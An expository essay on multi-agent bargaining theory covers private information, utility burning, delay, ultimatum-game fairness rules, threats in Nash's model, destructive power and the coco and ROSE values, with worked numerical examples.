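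The result depends on who owns the object at the start. If the owner values it at $20 or $100 and the buyer values it at $0 or $80, a fixed price of $50 is enough. They trade only when the owner's value is $20 and the buyer's is $80, which is the only case where trade is worthwhile. A fixed price can also work when only one agent's value is private. In the earlier example of two agents in one company, a job costs Agent 1 five credits and is worth either 4 or 9 to Agent 2. If Agent 1 offers to run it for 6 credits and won't negotiate, Agent 2 accepts only when the job is worth 9, which is more than it costs to run.

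Larger groups do worse when everyone has a veto. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite about projects that benefit everyone and need everyone's consent. As the number of agents grows, the probability that they fund the project falls to zero, even in a case where they all know it could make them better off. The Academy suggests that this may explain why French villages, which required unanimity, were slower than English ones to drain marshland.

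Utility is less transferable when types are private because agents cannot direct a payment to only one type. If the traders gave strong sellers an extra dollar, weak sellers would claim to be strong and collect it too. The traders can help strong types only by changing the terms of trade. Moving from the top row of the plans to the bottom row raises a strong trader's expected profit by $5 but lowers a weak trader's by $8.33, and no side payment can improve on this rate. As Salamanca puts it, the traders can pay each other in money, but incentive constraints restrict which payments they can attach to which reports.

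Virtual utility already accounts for the losses needed to keep agents honest. If agents could transfer it freely once their types were known, an incentive-efficient plan would still be efficient. Myerson therefore treats free transfers of virtual utility as the strongest transferability assumption that makes sense with private information. Like the fictitious transfers behind the Nash solution, these transfers are a device for analysing agreements, and they give the agents no new way to pay each other. If agents can verify each other's types when they carry out the agreement, the incentive constraints disappear. Salamanca proves that, in this case, Myerson's solution for two agents who can pay each other gives the same average payoffs as Kalai and Kalai's coco value.

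### Agents that are unsure who their partners are

Agents who cannot communicate have to guess what the others want, although they also cannot lie about their own utilities. Treutlein asks how much such agents can gain from helping one another. In his model, many agents each have one of two kinds of values. Each agent believes that any other agent has the opposite values with probability b and shares its own values otherwise. Each agent splits its resources between the two kinds of values. Because there are so many agents, each one's effect on its own utility is negligible compared with everyone else's.

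Suppose first that utility is the square root of the resources spent. If all agents spend a share s on the values they do not hold, each expects to receive, per other agent,

(1 − b)√(1 − s) + b√s

The first part comes from agents who share its values and the second from those who don't. With no cooperation, s = 0 and the total is 1 − b. The two kinds of agents are in symmetric positions, so the Nash solution maximizes the total. If b is 1/2, each agent spends half of its resources on the other values. If b is 1/4, it spends a tenth, and if b is 1/10, only about 1%.

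In a second version of the model, utility is the logarithm of resources, and each agent has either 100 or a billion units. Each agent then spends the share b on the other values. The table, calculated from Treutlein's formulas, shows the gains from cooperation as a percentage of utility without cooperation.

| Belief that another agent has the opposite values (b) | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units | Logarithm, a billion units |
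|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square-root utilities, the gains fall roughly with the square of b, which Armstrong called a "double decrease". When agents with the opposite values seem less likely to exist, their help is worth less in expectation, and they also give less because they have the same doubts. With logarithmic utilities and a billion units of resources, the gains fall almost in proportion to b. An agent that gives up a tenth of its resources reduces its contribution to its own values by only 0.1 and raises its contribution to the other values from 0 to 18.4, so even a small chance of receiving such help is valuable. The percentages in the logarithmic columns depend on setting utility to zero at one unit of resources, so how fast they fall is more informative than their size.

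The gains shrink because each agent expects others to resemble it, and agents with the same values have nothing to trade. Uncertainty about partners does not in itself reduce the gains, which are largest when each agent thinks the two kinds of values equally likely. Treutlein shows that doubts about whether others can help or will cooperate reduce the gains in the same way as the expectation of similarity. His calculations assume that all agents start from the same prior beliefs and differ only because each has learned its own type. He warns that without this assumption the gains could be even smaller, or the analysis could break down completely.

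## What does it matter that an agent can lower its own utility?

Free disposal is an agent's power to lower its own utility without affecting anyone else's. An agent that uses this power *burns* utility. Free disposal can change what agents agree on because it can make equal gains possible and let an agent prove a private claim, deter an unfair offer or make a credible demand.

### Making equal gains possible

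Suppose two agents can choose a plan worth (1, 4), a plan worth (2, 3), or a lottery, and get (0, 0) if they disagree. Every feasible combination except (0, 0) gives Agent 2 at least 1.5 times as much as Agent 1, so the agents can gain equally only by not cooperating. If Agent 2 can discard 1 unit of utility, they can carry out the second plan and reach (2, 2).

Neither the Nash solution nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires an agent to discard utility here. The Nash solution is (2, 3), which has the largest product of utilities. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the agents choose the second plan with probability 2/3 and get (1.67, 3.33), which gives each agent 83% of its maximum utility.

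With three agents, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can need disposal too. Suppose disagreement gives everyone 0 and the only two plans are worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each agent's best outcome is 1, so giving all three the same fraction of their best outcome means giving them equal utilities. But Agent 3 always gets as much as the other two combined, so their utilities are equal only under disagreement. If Agent 3 can discard half its utility, a coin toss between the plans gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5.

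Under a rule of strictly equal gains, new options never hurt either agent. The rule requires discarding utility to reach (2, 2), even though (2, 3) is better for Agent 2 and no worse for Agent 1. Suppose the agents instead equalized their gains as far as possible and then let Agent 2 keep the extra 1. If they later discovered a plan worth (2.6, 2.6), they would switch to it and Agent 2 would lose 0.4, so Agent 2 would have a reason to hide new plans. Under strictly equal gains, the same discovery raises both agents from 2 to 2.6.

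The option to discard utility can affect the result even when nobody uses it. Salamanca Lugo gives a game in which three agents can work only in pairs, one pair at a time. With his utilities multiplied by six, Agent 1 gets 2 and its partner gets 4 in either pair that includes Agent 1, while Agents 2 and 3 get 3 each if they work together. Without disposal, Harsanyi's rule, which balances what each agent gains from the others' membership, has no solution in this game. If Agent 1's partner can discard 2, each pair can divide its gains equally, and the rule gives the three agents 1.33, 2.33 and 2.33. The agents can get these amounts on average by choosing one of the pairs at random, without discarding anything. Disposal matters only for working out what each pair would have agreed on without the third agent.

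Whether a real agent can lower its own utility without affecting others depends on what it cares about. An agent with a share of a cluster can leave its hours idle, and one with credits can delete them. But if two agents maintain the same software, neither can make it worse for itself alone. An agent that cares only about how many patients recover can lower its utility only by letting fewer recover, which other agents may care about too. An agent that can burn money may be burning its owner's, and the owner may forbid it. A promise to discard something also needs to be enforced, because the agent has no reason to keep it once the others have done their part.

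### Proving a private claim

Suppose two agents must choose plan A or plan B. Agent 2 gets utility 2 from B and 0 from A. Agent 1 gets 0 from B and either 1 or 9 from A, with equal probability, and only Agent 1 knows which.

Without burning or payments, no incentive-compatible rule can treat the two types differently, because both want the highest possible chance of A. A coin toss gives Agent 1 an average utility of 2.5 and Agent 2 an average utility of 1.

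Now suppose the agents choose A if Agent 1 burns 1, and B otherwise. The type that prefers A by 9 burns 1 and keeps 8. The type that prefers A by 1 would gain nothing by burning, so it may as well accept B. A burn slightly larger than 1 would make it strictly prefer B. Agent 1's average rises to 4, while Agent 2's stays at 1.

| Rule | Agent 1 if it prefers A by 1 | Agent 1 if it prefers A by 9 | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average |
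|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| A if Agent 1 burns 1, otherwise B | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| A if Agent 1 pays Agent 2 1, otherwise B | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Agent 1 pays 0.5 for A, or gets 0.5 for accepting B | 0.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The low type is worse off under the burning rule, because it gets B for certain instead of an even chance of A. Agent 1 would accept the rule before learning its type, but might refuse it after learning that its type is low. No other burning rule avoids this problem, because agent 2 gets an average of 1 only if the average chance of A is at most one half. Raising the high type's chance above one half therefore means lowering the low type's chance below one half.

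If the agents can pay each other and value payments equally, burning is unnecessary. Agent 1 proves just as much by paying the 1 to Agent 2 as by burning it, and Agent 2 benefits. The rule in the last row is better still, because it also compensates the low type. Under that rule, the high type gains 4 compared with the coin toss and nobody loses. Burning is mainly useful to agents who have something they can destroy but can't hand over. Burning also needs no common utility scale, since the burn only has to be the right size on Agent 1's own scale.

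Burning can easily destroy more utility than the information adds. If the high type preferred A by only 2, the burning rule would give Agent 1 an average of 0.5, compared with 0.75 from the coin toss. The high type must prefer A by more than 3 for burning to help. If Agent 1's preference were instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, a rule that required a burn of 5 would give Agent 1 an average of 1.25, half of what the coin toss gives. Agent 2 would get 1 either way. In these examples, burning helps only when strong preferences are much stronger than weak ones.

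An agent can prove its claim by burning slightly more utility than it would gain by lying, which is sometimes little compared with what an honest agent stands to gain. In another of Salamanca Lugo's examples, Agent 1 always prefers the same decision, while Agent 2 wants whichever decision fits the facts, which only Agent 1 knows. Suppose Agent 1 gains 5 from its preferred decision when the facts support it and 0.1 when they don't. Agent 1 can then show that the facts support it by burning slightly more than 0.1. In Salamanca Lugo's version, Agent 1 achieves the same effect by accepting a small risk of burning everything instead of a certain small burn.

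Agents can burn utility without hurting honest agents if the burning hurts only liars. Suppose Agent 1 values a machine at either 2 (the high type) or 1 (the low type), and the high type could gain by pretending to be the low type. The agents can agree that anyone who claims to value the machine at 1 gets it without the graphics cards. If only the high type uses the cards, and the rest of the machine is worthless to it, lying gains the high type nothing and the honest low type loses nothing. In a game of Salamanca Lugo's with these values, burning utility this way allows Agent 2 and both types of Agent 1 to expect 0.95 each. Without it, the high type always gets at least twice as much as the low type, because it can imitate the low type, so no agreement can give everyone the same positive gain.

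### Waiting as proof

An agent can also prove how much it needs a deal by how long it waits. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) found equilibria in which bargainers delay to signal their relative strength, and this delay persists even when they can make offers in quicker succession. According to *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, a trader who expects large gains is more impatient and so concedes earlier. In that model, a buyer and seller eventually make every worthwhile trade, but only after a delay that reduces their gains.

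Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023), in *Bargaining Under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay*, turn this into a precise rule. A seller has a private cost c, and a buyer has a private value v, both between 0 and 1. They report these numbers. If v is greater than c, they trade at the price halfway between them, but only after waiting until the gains from trade have shrunk to a fraction v − c of their original size. Each trader ends up with

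½(v − c)²

Suppose the seller's cost is 0.2 and the buyer's value is 0.8. They trade at 0.5, after waiting until 60% of the gains remain. The buyer gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the buyer claims a value of 0.6, the price drops to 0.4, but the traders wait until only 40% remains, so the buyer gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In general, a buyer who reports r gets

(r − c) × (v − (c + r)/2)

The buyer's utility is largest when it reports its true value (r = v), whatever the seller reports. The seller also does best by reporting its true value, whatever the buyer reports, so neither needs to know the probabilities of the other's possible values. In contrast, Myerson's plans for the weak and strong traders depend on those probabilities.

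Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prove that this is the only rule that meets five conditions. Reporting honestly must be best for each trader, whatever the other reports, and no trader may lose by taking part. When the time to trade comes, the traders must not be able to find a better deal for both. The delay may depend only on the total gain from trade, and for some reports there must be no delay. Equal division follows from these conditions and doesn't have to be assumed.

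The rule extends to larger groups whose members can pay one another. With N agents, the group keeps a fraction (actual gain / largest possible gain)^(N − 1) of the actual gain. The loss is at most a quarter of the largest possible gain for two agents, about 38% for three, and about 47% for four.

These limits make the waste look smaller than it is. If a trade would produce half the largest possible gain, losing a quarter of the largest possible gain means losing half of what the trade would produce. If costs and values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, traders lose half of all potential gains on average under the delay rule. The best voluntary rule for these probabilities, which Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out, preserves 84% of the gains. Even a fixed price of 0.5 preserves 75%, and traders have no reason to lie about whether they accept it. But with the fixed price,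 traders lose a gain of almost 0.5 if the seller's cost is just above 0.5 and the buyer's value is 1, while the delay rule never loses more than 0.25. Delay is therefore more attractive when nobody knows what costs and values to expect.

The rule also works if, instead of waiting, agents trade with probability v − c, or trade at once and destroy part of the goods. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk credit Hartline and Roughgarden (2008) with showing how partial destruction of goods can create incentives. All these methods provide proof by lowering both agents' utilities, whereas burning one's own utility leaves the other agent's unchanged.

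Delay also gives the agents a reason to renegotiate. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk show that traders can reach the rule's outcome by making alternating offers, without binding themselves in advance. In the example, the seller waits until 80% of the gains remain and then asks for 0.6. The buyer infers from this that the seller's cost is 0.2, waits until 60% remain, and offers 0.5, which the seller accepts. Both would have been better off if the buyer had offered 0.5 immediately. The buyer waits because the seller would take an earlier offer as a sign of desperation and demand all the gains. The equilibrium depends on the seller interpreting the offer this way, even though it may be a sensible suggestion.

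An agent can prove something by waiting only if waiting lowers its utility, which a day's delay may not do for a software agent. An agent whose owner is in no hurry can also pass for one with little to gain. Accepting a chance of no deal is harder to fake because it doesn't depend on patience, but it works only if the agents can't try again. Despite these problems, agents may have no better way to make private information affect a deal, since van Damme and Lang's theorem shows that private outside options often can't do so without waste.

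### Deterring unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and otherwise both get nothing. A responder who accepts any offer above zero invites offers of $1. But if responders reject everything below a fair share, two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness get nothing. The online article *Ultimatum game* describes a compromise by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The responder accepts any offer that is at least fair, and accepts lower offers with a probability just small enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

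Suppose the responder considers $5 fair and gets an offer of $4. The proposer would keep $6, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. On average the proposer gets slightly less than $5, the amount it could have had by making a fair offer. The responder averages about $3.33. In general, the acceptance probability is just under

5 / (10 − offer)

The table compares this rule with how often people accepted each offer in an experiment that *Ultimatum game* cites. The figures for the rule are upper limits.

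| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Responder's average under the rule | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

The rule uses the highest acceptance probability that still gives the proposer no reason to make an unfair offer. A lower probability, such as 40% for an offer of $4, would also deter the offer but waste more money. People reject low offers much more often than this rule requires. *Ultimatum game* suggests that this may make sense when some responders are softer than others and the proposer can't tell them apart, because the rule's probabilities may then be too high to deter low offers. For example, if most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70%, but more than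 one in fourteen accept it with a probability of 90%, a proposer does better by offering $3 than $5.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed an earlier version without random rejection. It considers two agents who would each get 8 without cooperating and 12 under a deal that one of them considers fair. That agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other 14, because accepting would reward the other for demanding more. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, since the other also does worse than under the fair deal. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this idea and shows how much the agents lose when both sincerely want more. In one example, full cooperation would give each agent 1, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which an agent falls short of 1.1, it insists that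 the other fall at least a further 0.1 below 0.8. They settle at about 0.77 each, well below 1 but above the 0 they would get without cooperating.

The rule works even when the agents have no common utility scale. The acceptance probability must be below the ratio

proposer's gain from the fair deal / proposer's gain from its own offer

Rescaling the proposer's utility function multiplies both gains by the same factor, which cancels out. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent has some standard for a fair deal, such as the Nash solution, but the rule doesn't define one.

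The ratio does depend on the shape of the proposer's true utility function, which may be private. Suppose the proposer values money linearly but claims that its utility is the square root of its money. If it offers $1, a responder who believes the claim accepts with probability √5/√9, or about 75%, instead of 56%. The proposer then averages $6.71. The responder accepts more often because it thinks $9 is not much better than $5 for the proposer, so a small risk of rejection seems enough to deter the proposer from trying to keep $9.

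The problem remains if the responder also uses the claimed utility function to calculate the fair deal. If the responder values money linearly, the Nash solution gives a proposer who claims square-root utility only $3.33. The responder then accepts an offer of $1 with a probability of about 61%, and the lying proposer still averages $5.48. It can raise that average to $7.16 by claiming to value money by its tenth root. A cautious responder could set the acceptance probability low enough to deter any proposer it considers plausible, but it would then reject honest proposers more often than necessary.

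A hidden alternative can also make an unfair offer profitable. Suppose the proposer offers $4 but could get $3 elsewhere if the responder rejects. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the proposer averages $5.50, more than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. To deter the unfair offer, the responder would have to accept with a probability below 2/3. Yudkowsky warns that an agent must take the other side's costs and opportunities into account.

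Rejection must also be final. Readers discussing *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* pointed out that a proposer could offer $1 and then, if the responder refuses, offer $5. If the responder applies the rule to the first offer and accepts the second because it is fair, the proposer averages about $7.22. The responder could refuse all further offers, but it would then miss good deals when the proposer returns with new information rather than a new tactic. Another suggestion was to reject or counter every early offer and apply the rule only to the proposer's last one, but this requires knowing which offer is the last.

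### Making a demand credible

An agent can make a demand credible by arranging to lose utility if it backs down. Suppose two agents would normally split 10 credits equally. Agent 1 puts 7 credits into a contract that destroys them if it accepts less than 7 of the 10. Accepting 5 would then leave it 2 credits worse off than no deal. Agent 2 can see this, so it has to choose between 3 credits and nothing. It takes 3, and Agent 1 gets 7 without any credits being destroyed.

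The penalty has to be large enough that Agent 1 would rather reject a low offer than accept it. If it were only 3 credits, Agent 1 would still gain 2 by accepting an offer of 5. Agent 2 could then offer 5 despite the commitment, and Agent 1 would end up with less than if it had never committed. The contract also has to cover side deals, or Agent 2 could give Agent 1 the 7 credits on condition that it return 2 of them later.

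If both agents make this commitment at the same time, their demands total 14 credits but only 10 are available, so neither gets anything. The table shows Agent 1's result first.

| | Agent 2 commits | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 commits | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Agent 1 does not | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

An agent gains by committing if the other is less than 40% likely to commit. If neither agent can tell what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with 40% probability. They then clash 16% of the time, and each averages 4.2 credits. If neither could burn its own credits, each would get 5 instead.

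Yudkowsky's rule can also deter such commitments. If Agent 2 gives in to a demand for 7 with a probability just under 5/7, Agent 1 averages slightly less than 5 and would have done better not to commit. *Ultimatum game* applies the same reasoning to a responder that a designer has programmed to reject anything below $9. The proposer should offer it $9 with a probability of at most 55%, or designers will build more responders like it. The article makes an exception for natural obstacles, such as a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. A farmer should still harvest it, since the field doesn't respond to incentives.

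That exception gives agents a reason to look like natural obstacles. One reader of *How to Give in to Threats* compared this to a company that handles complaints through staff who have no authority to negotiate. An owner could send an AI agent with a fixed minimum price that it cannot change. The agent's demand would then be credible without a deposit. A proposer that follows the rule therefore has to consider both whether the agent itself can respond and who benefits from its inflexibility.

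The rule deters only agents who take it into account before they commit. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that we can't count on agents to do so. An agent that waits to see the other's policy gives up the chance to influence it, so each has a reason to fix its demand before seeing the other's policy. Two agents who reason this way are playing the game in the table, even if both are highly intelligent. The problem remains if each can act as though it had committed before learning anything about the other, because their demands may still be incompatible.

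DiGiovanni also doubts that agents would always accept a procedure that softens the consequences of a clash, such as making gradually worse offers until the offers meet. An agent that expects the other to back down may refuse, because the other can risk demanding more once it knows that a clash won't be too harmful. The other agent could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure. Safe Pareto improvements face a similar problem, since they are meant to leave every agent at least as well off however the bargaining would have gone.

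DiGiovanni nevertheless expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more agents will accept them. Private information is another reason to expect this, because an agent that has committed to demanding 7 credits can't lower its demand if the other agent turns out to have an alternative worth more than the remaining 3.

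## What if agents can threaten to lower each other's utility?

Bargaining solutions measure gains from the disagreement point, so an agent can raise its share by making disagreement worse for the other. Suppose two agents can earn 10 credits together and nothing apart, and they split the gain equally. Each gets 5. More generally, if they can earn S together and would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, Agent 1 gets

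(S + d₁ − d₂) / 2

Every credit that Agent 1 takes off d₂ is worth half a credit to it, even if talks never fail.

An agent weakens its own position if it would harm only itself when talks fail. If Agent 1 would burn 2 of its own credits, it gets 4 instead of 5. (The commitments in the previous section worked because an agent would burn credits if it gave in, not if talks failed.) Suppose instead that Agent 1 can threaten to jam Agent 2's servers, in which case Agent 1 would lose 2 credits and Agent 2 would lose 6. The threat gets Agent 1 (10 − 2 + 6)/2 = 7 credits, leaving Agent 2 with 3. A threat of harm helps the agent that makes it whenever the other agent would lose more from the harm.

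Threatening to withhold help works the same way. Suppose Agent 1 has been giving Agent 2 data that cost 2 credits to collect and are worth 6 to Agent 2, so the agents can now earn 14 together. If Agent 1 would keep supplying the data without a deal, the disagreement point is (−2, 6), and the agents get 3 and 11. If it would stop, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and each gets 7.

The formula doesn't distinguish a threat from a refusal to work for nothing. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) proposes a test for the law on blackmail and duress, under which a threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. Agent 1 would stop supplying the data even if it couldn't make threats, because stopping saves it 2 credits, but it has no such reason to jam the servers.

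### Nash's threat game

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's bargaining model to include threats. Each agent first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if they don't reach an agreement, and learns the other's threat. Both agents then demand a utility at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each agent gets what it demanded, and otherwise both must carry out their threats. If there is slight uncertainty about which demands are compatible, the agents end up with approximately the Nash bargaining solution, where the disagreement point is the utilities they would get if both carried out their threats. Each agent therefore chooses its threat to increase its own utility in that bargain.

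Treutlein gives an example with the following payoffs, Agent 1's first. The names of the actions are added here for convenience.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 acts selfishly | Agent 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Agent 1 acts selfishly | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without bargaining, the only equilibrium is for both agents to act selfishly and get 3. If Agent 2 attacks instead, it loses 1 and Agent 1 loses 6. The next table shows the Nash solution that results from using each pair of actions as threats.

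| | Agent 2 threatens to cooperate | Agent 2 threatens to act selfishly | Agent 2 threatens to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 threatens to cooperate | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Agent 1 threatens to act selfishly | 5, 2 | 4, 4 | 2.5, 4.75 |

Agent 1 does best by threatening to act selfishly, whatever Agent 2 threatens. Agent 2's best reply is to threaten an attack, so they agree on (2.5, 4.75). Treutlein points out that Agent 1's 2.5 is less than the 3 it would get in the ordinary equilibrium without bargaining. If both had threatened to act selfishly, they would have agreed on (4, 4).

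If talks failed, Agent 2 would rather act selfishly than attack, so its threat matters only if it can commit to carrying it out. Treutlein notes that people often can't make such commitments. This may be easier for software, whose owner can fix its response in advance. Treutlein also thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, in which case they should not measure gains from the outcome that the other side threatened.

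The agents would then need another disagreement point. Treutlein shows that the obvious candidate, the ordinary equilibrium, can fail with three agents. Suppose Agents 1 and 2 each pursue their own goals, which also benefits Agent 3, and the three get utilities (5, 5, 15). If Agents 1 and 2 switch to a goal they share, the utilities become (8, 8, 5). They only stop doing something that helped Agent 3, without threatening anyone. But no feasible agreement gives Agent 3 its original 15 and the other two 8 each, so Agents 1 and 2 would rather leave.

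Treutlein suggests a default in which the other agents may form any group and choose any plan that is efficient for that group, but may not make threats. In the example, Agent 3's default falls to 5. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the Nash solution with (5, 5, 5) as the default is (7, 7, 11), and Agents 1 and 2 can still get 8 each without Agent 3.

### Destroying possible agreements

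In Nash's model, agents carry out threats only after talks have failed for good. *Bargaining and Destructive Power* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2007) studies agents that can destroy possible agreements while still negotiating.

In their example, a firm and a union can each rule out the plans the other likes best without losing the plans it wants itself. They bargain over wages and working hours L, where L is between 0 and 1. The firm's revenue equals L, and the union's utility is √(wages × (1 − L)). If an efficient plan gives the union u, the firm's profit is 1 − 2u. The union can neglect the machines so that the firm can't use long hours. If the machines' capacity falls to 0.8, the firm's highest possible profit falls from 1 to 0.8, but every efficient plan that gives the union at least 0.2 remains possible. The firm can switch to a technology that produces nothing below a minimum number of hours.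 If the minimum is 0.7, the union's highest possible utility falls from 0.5 to 0.46, but every efficient plan that gives the union 0.3 or less remains possible.

In the general model, two agents take turns. On each turn, an agent removes a piece of the feasible set, up to a small maximum area that is the same for both, and proposes one of the remaining points. The other agent accepts or takes its own turn. The remaining set must stay convex and allow free disposal. Removing points doesn't affect the disagreement point, which is the reverse of Nash's assumption. Both agents know all this, and both prefer to receive a given utility sooner.

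We can find the solution by reasoning backward. Once the feasible set has shrunk to a rectangle, one corner gives both agents the most they can still get, so they agree on it. Before that, each agent would remove the plans that the other likes best, because removing less would leave it with a worse corner. The agents have equal power, so they would remove equal areas. Since both can foresee the final corner, they agree on it immediately, without removing any plans. A line from the disagreement point through this corner divides the original feasible set into two equal areas.

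In the cluster example, Agent 1's share is 0.645, between the Nash share of 0.667 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 0.618. If Agent 2's utility function is multiplied by ten, to 10√(1 − x), both areas become ten times as large and the share stays the same, so the agents don't need a common utility scale.

One-sided options matter here even if no agent would choose them. Suppose again that two agents can divide 2 units of utility, but Agent 1 can receive at most 1 while Agent 2 can receive all 2. The Nash solution is (1, 1), but Dasgupta and Maskin's is (0.75, 1.25). Agent 2 benefits from its one-sided options because Agent 1 would have to use up moves to destroy them.

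Dasgupta and Maskin also derive their solution from axioms. They keep efficiency, scale invariance and symmetry, but replace Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a deletion axiom. Suppose we remove all outcomes that give one agent more than some level of utility, and all outcomes that give the other agent more than some level. If the two removed areas are equal, the change must not make either agent better off.

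If one agent can destroy more per turn than the other, the solution moves in its favour, and a large enough imbalance can move the solution to any point on the frontier. The immediate agreement depends on both agents knowing each other's power. If they were unsure of it, they would normally destroy something before agreeing. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that this may help explain long strikes, because the parties can exchange offers quickly but need time to show how much damage they can do.

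### How the coco value rewards harm

Kalai and Kalai show that when agents can pay each other, all the major solutions with variable threats coincide, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten. The coco value is a formula for this common solution. It splits the largest total equally and then adjusts the split by a competitive term.

In Kalai and Kalai's hot-dog example, the coco value gave Vendor 1 $440 and Vendor 2 $240. Suppose Vendor 2 could destroy $200 of Vendor 1's profit each day, wherever either of them works, at no cost to itself. The largest possible total profit is still $680, but the competitive term falls from 100 to 0, so each vendor gets $340. Vendor 2 gains $100 from a threat it never carries out. If carrying out the threat would cost Vendor 2 $50, it would still gain $75. If it could destroy $1,000 at no cost, it would get $740, and Vendor 1 would have to pay $660,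 which is more than the $600 it earns.

Now suppose Vendor 2 can instead lend Vendor 1 a van, again at no cost, that raises Vendor 1's profit by $200. The total rises to $880, and the vendors get $540 and $340. Vendor 2 gains the same $100 as from the weapon, but Vendor 1 also gains $100.

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the coco value encourages agents to invent ever worse ways of hurting each other. Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that an agent never loses by having an extra action. If spoiling the food were Vendor 2's only possible action, Vendor 1 might reasonably pay it to change its situation. The axiom implies that Vendor 2 must get at least as much when it could also leave the food alone. But an extra action can hurt an agent in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for a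 collision and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, but if somebody fits a wheel, the other driver can demand that they take turns swerving.

One alternative is to measure gains from an equilibrium instead of from threats. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which agents can coordinate through a shared random signal, because they are easier to compute. If Vendor 2 couldn't spoil food, both vendors would go to the beach and earn $300 and $100, and splitting the remaining gains equally would again give $440 and $240. If spoiling food costs Vendor 2 even a cent, it won't do so in equilibrium, so the threat has no effect.

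There may be many equilibria, however, and small changes in preferences can have large effects. If Vendor 2 earned a cent by spoiling the food, it would do so in equilibrium, and its share would rise from about $240 to about $340. One reader defended the harsher fallback, arguing that an agent that can choose its policy in advance does better by committing to a harmful fallback if this improves its bargain, so expecting one isn't absurd.

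### The ROSE value

Diffractor then looked for a solution that threats cannot change. The main test is a *destruction game*, which is any game where each agent can also lower any agent's utility, including its own, by any amount up to a cap. An agent can do this alongside any action, and lowering another agent's utility doesn't reduce its own. The caps may differ, so one agent may be able to do great damage and another almost none. A solution is threat-resistant if adding these powers to a game never changes the utility any agent gets.

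Diffractor also wanted an efficient plan that gives each agent at least what it can guarantee itself. Duplicate actions should have no effect, and small changes in payoffs should have only small effects.

In the simplest case, one agent, Bob, acts and another, Alice, can only pay him. Suppose Bob can work for himself, for payoffs of 0 to Alice and 40 to Bob. He can also help Alice, for payoffs of 50 and 20, or attack her, for payoffs of −100 and 30. Under the coco value, Bob threatens to attack, and Alice ends up with −30 and Bob with 100. Under Diffractor's solution, Alice pays Bob just enough to make helping as good for him as his favourite option. She pays 20, so she ends up with 30 and Bob with 40.

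Diffractor proves that no other result fits the requirements if extra actions never hurt Bob, the only one with a choice of actions. The proof starts with a game where Bob can only help Alice or press a button that gives them (30, 40). Bob can guarantee himself 40, Alice is sure of at least 30, and the largest total is 70, so Alice must get 30 and Bob 40. By threat resistance, this doesn't change if Bob can also destroy utility. He could then produce (0, 40) or (−100, 30) by pressing the button and destroying the difference, so adding his original options of working for himself and attacking changes nothing. The last step removes the button and the power to destroy utility. Bob now has fewer options, so he can't get more than 40, but he can still get 40 by working for himself. Alice therefore gets the remaining 30.

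When both agents can act, the rule picks one of them at random to have the initiative. That agent commits to an action and assumes that the other will respond in its own interest. It can then pay the other just enough to choose a response that is better for the two of them together. Call the most that Agent 1 can get this way E₁, and define E₂ similarly. The agent without the initiative accepts these terms, but proposes the plan with the largest total and keeps whatever is left. Averaging over who has the initiative gives Agent 1

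½ × largest total + ½ × (E₁ − E₂)

This is the *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction. It has the same structure as the coco value, but compares how much each agent can extract from the other instead of how much better off one can be than the other.

When Vendor 1 has the initiative, it goes to the beach. Vendor 2 would earn $100 by joining it and $80 at the airport, so Vendor 1 pays Vendor 2 $20 to stay away and has $580 left. When Vendor 2 has the initiative, it also goes to the beach. Vendor 1 would earn $300 by joining it and $240 at the airport, so Vendor 2 would pay Vendor 1 $60 to stay away and keep $140 of its $200. Vendor 1 then proposes to work the beach alone instead, which brings their combined earnings to $680. Vendor 2 still gets $140, and Vendor 1 keeps $540. Averaged over the two cases, Vendor 1 gets $560 and Vendor 2 gets $120.

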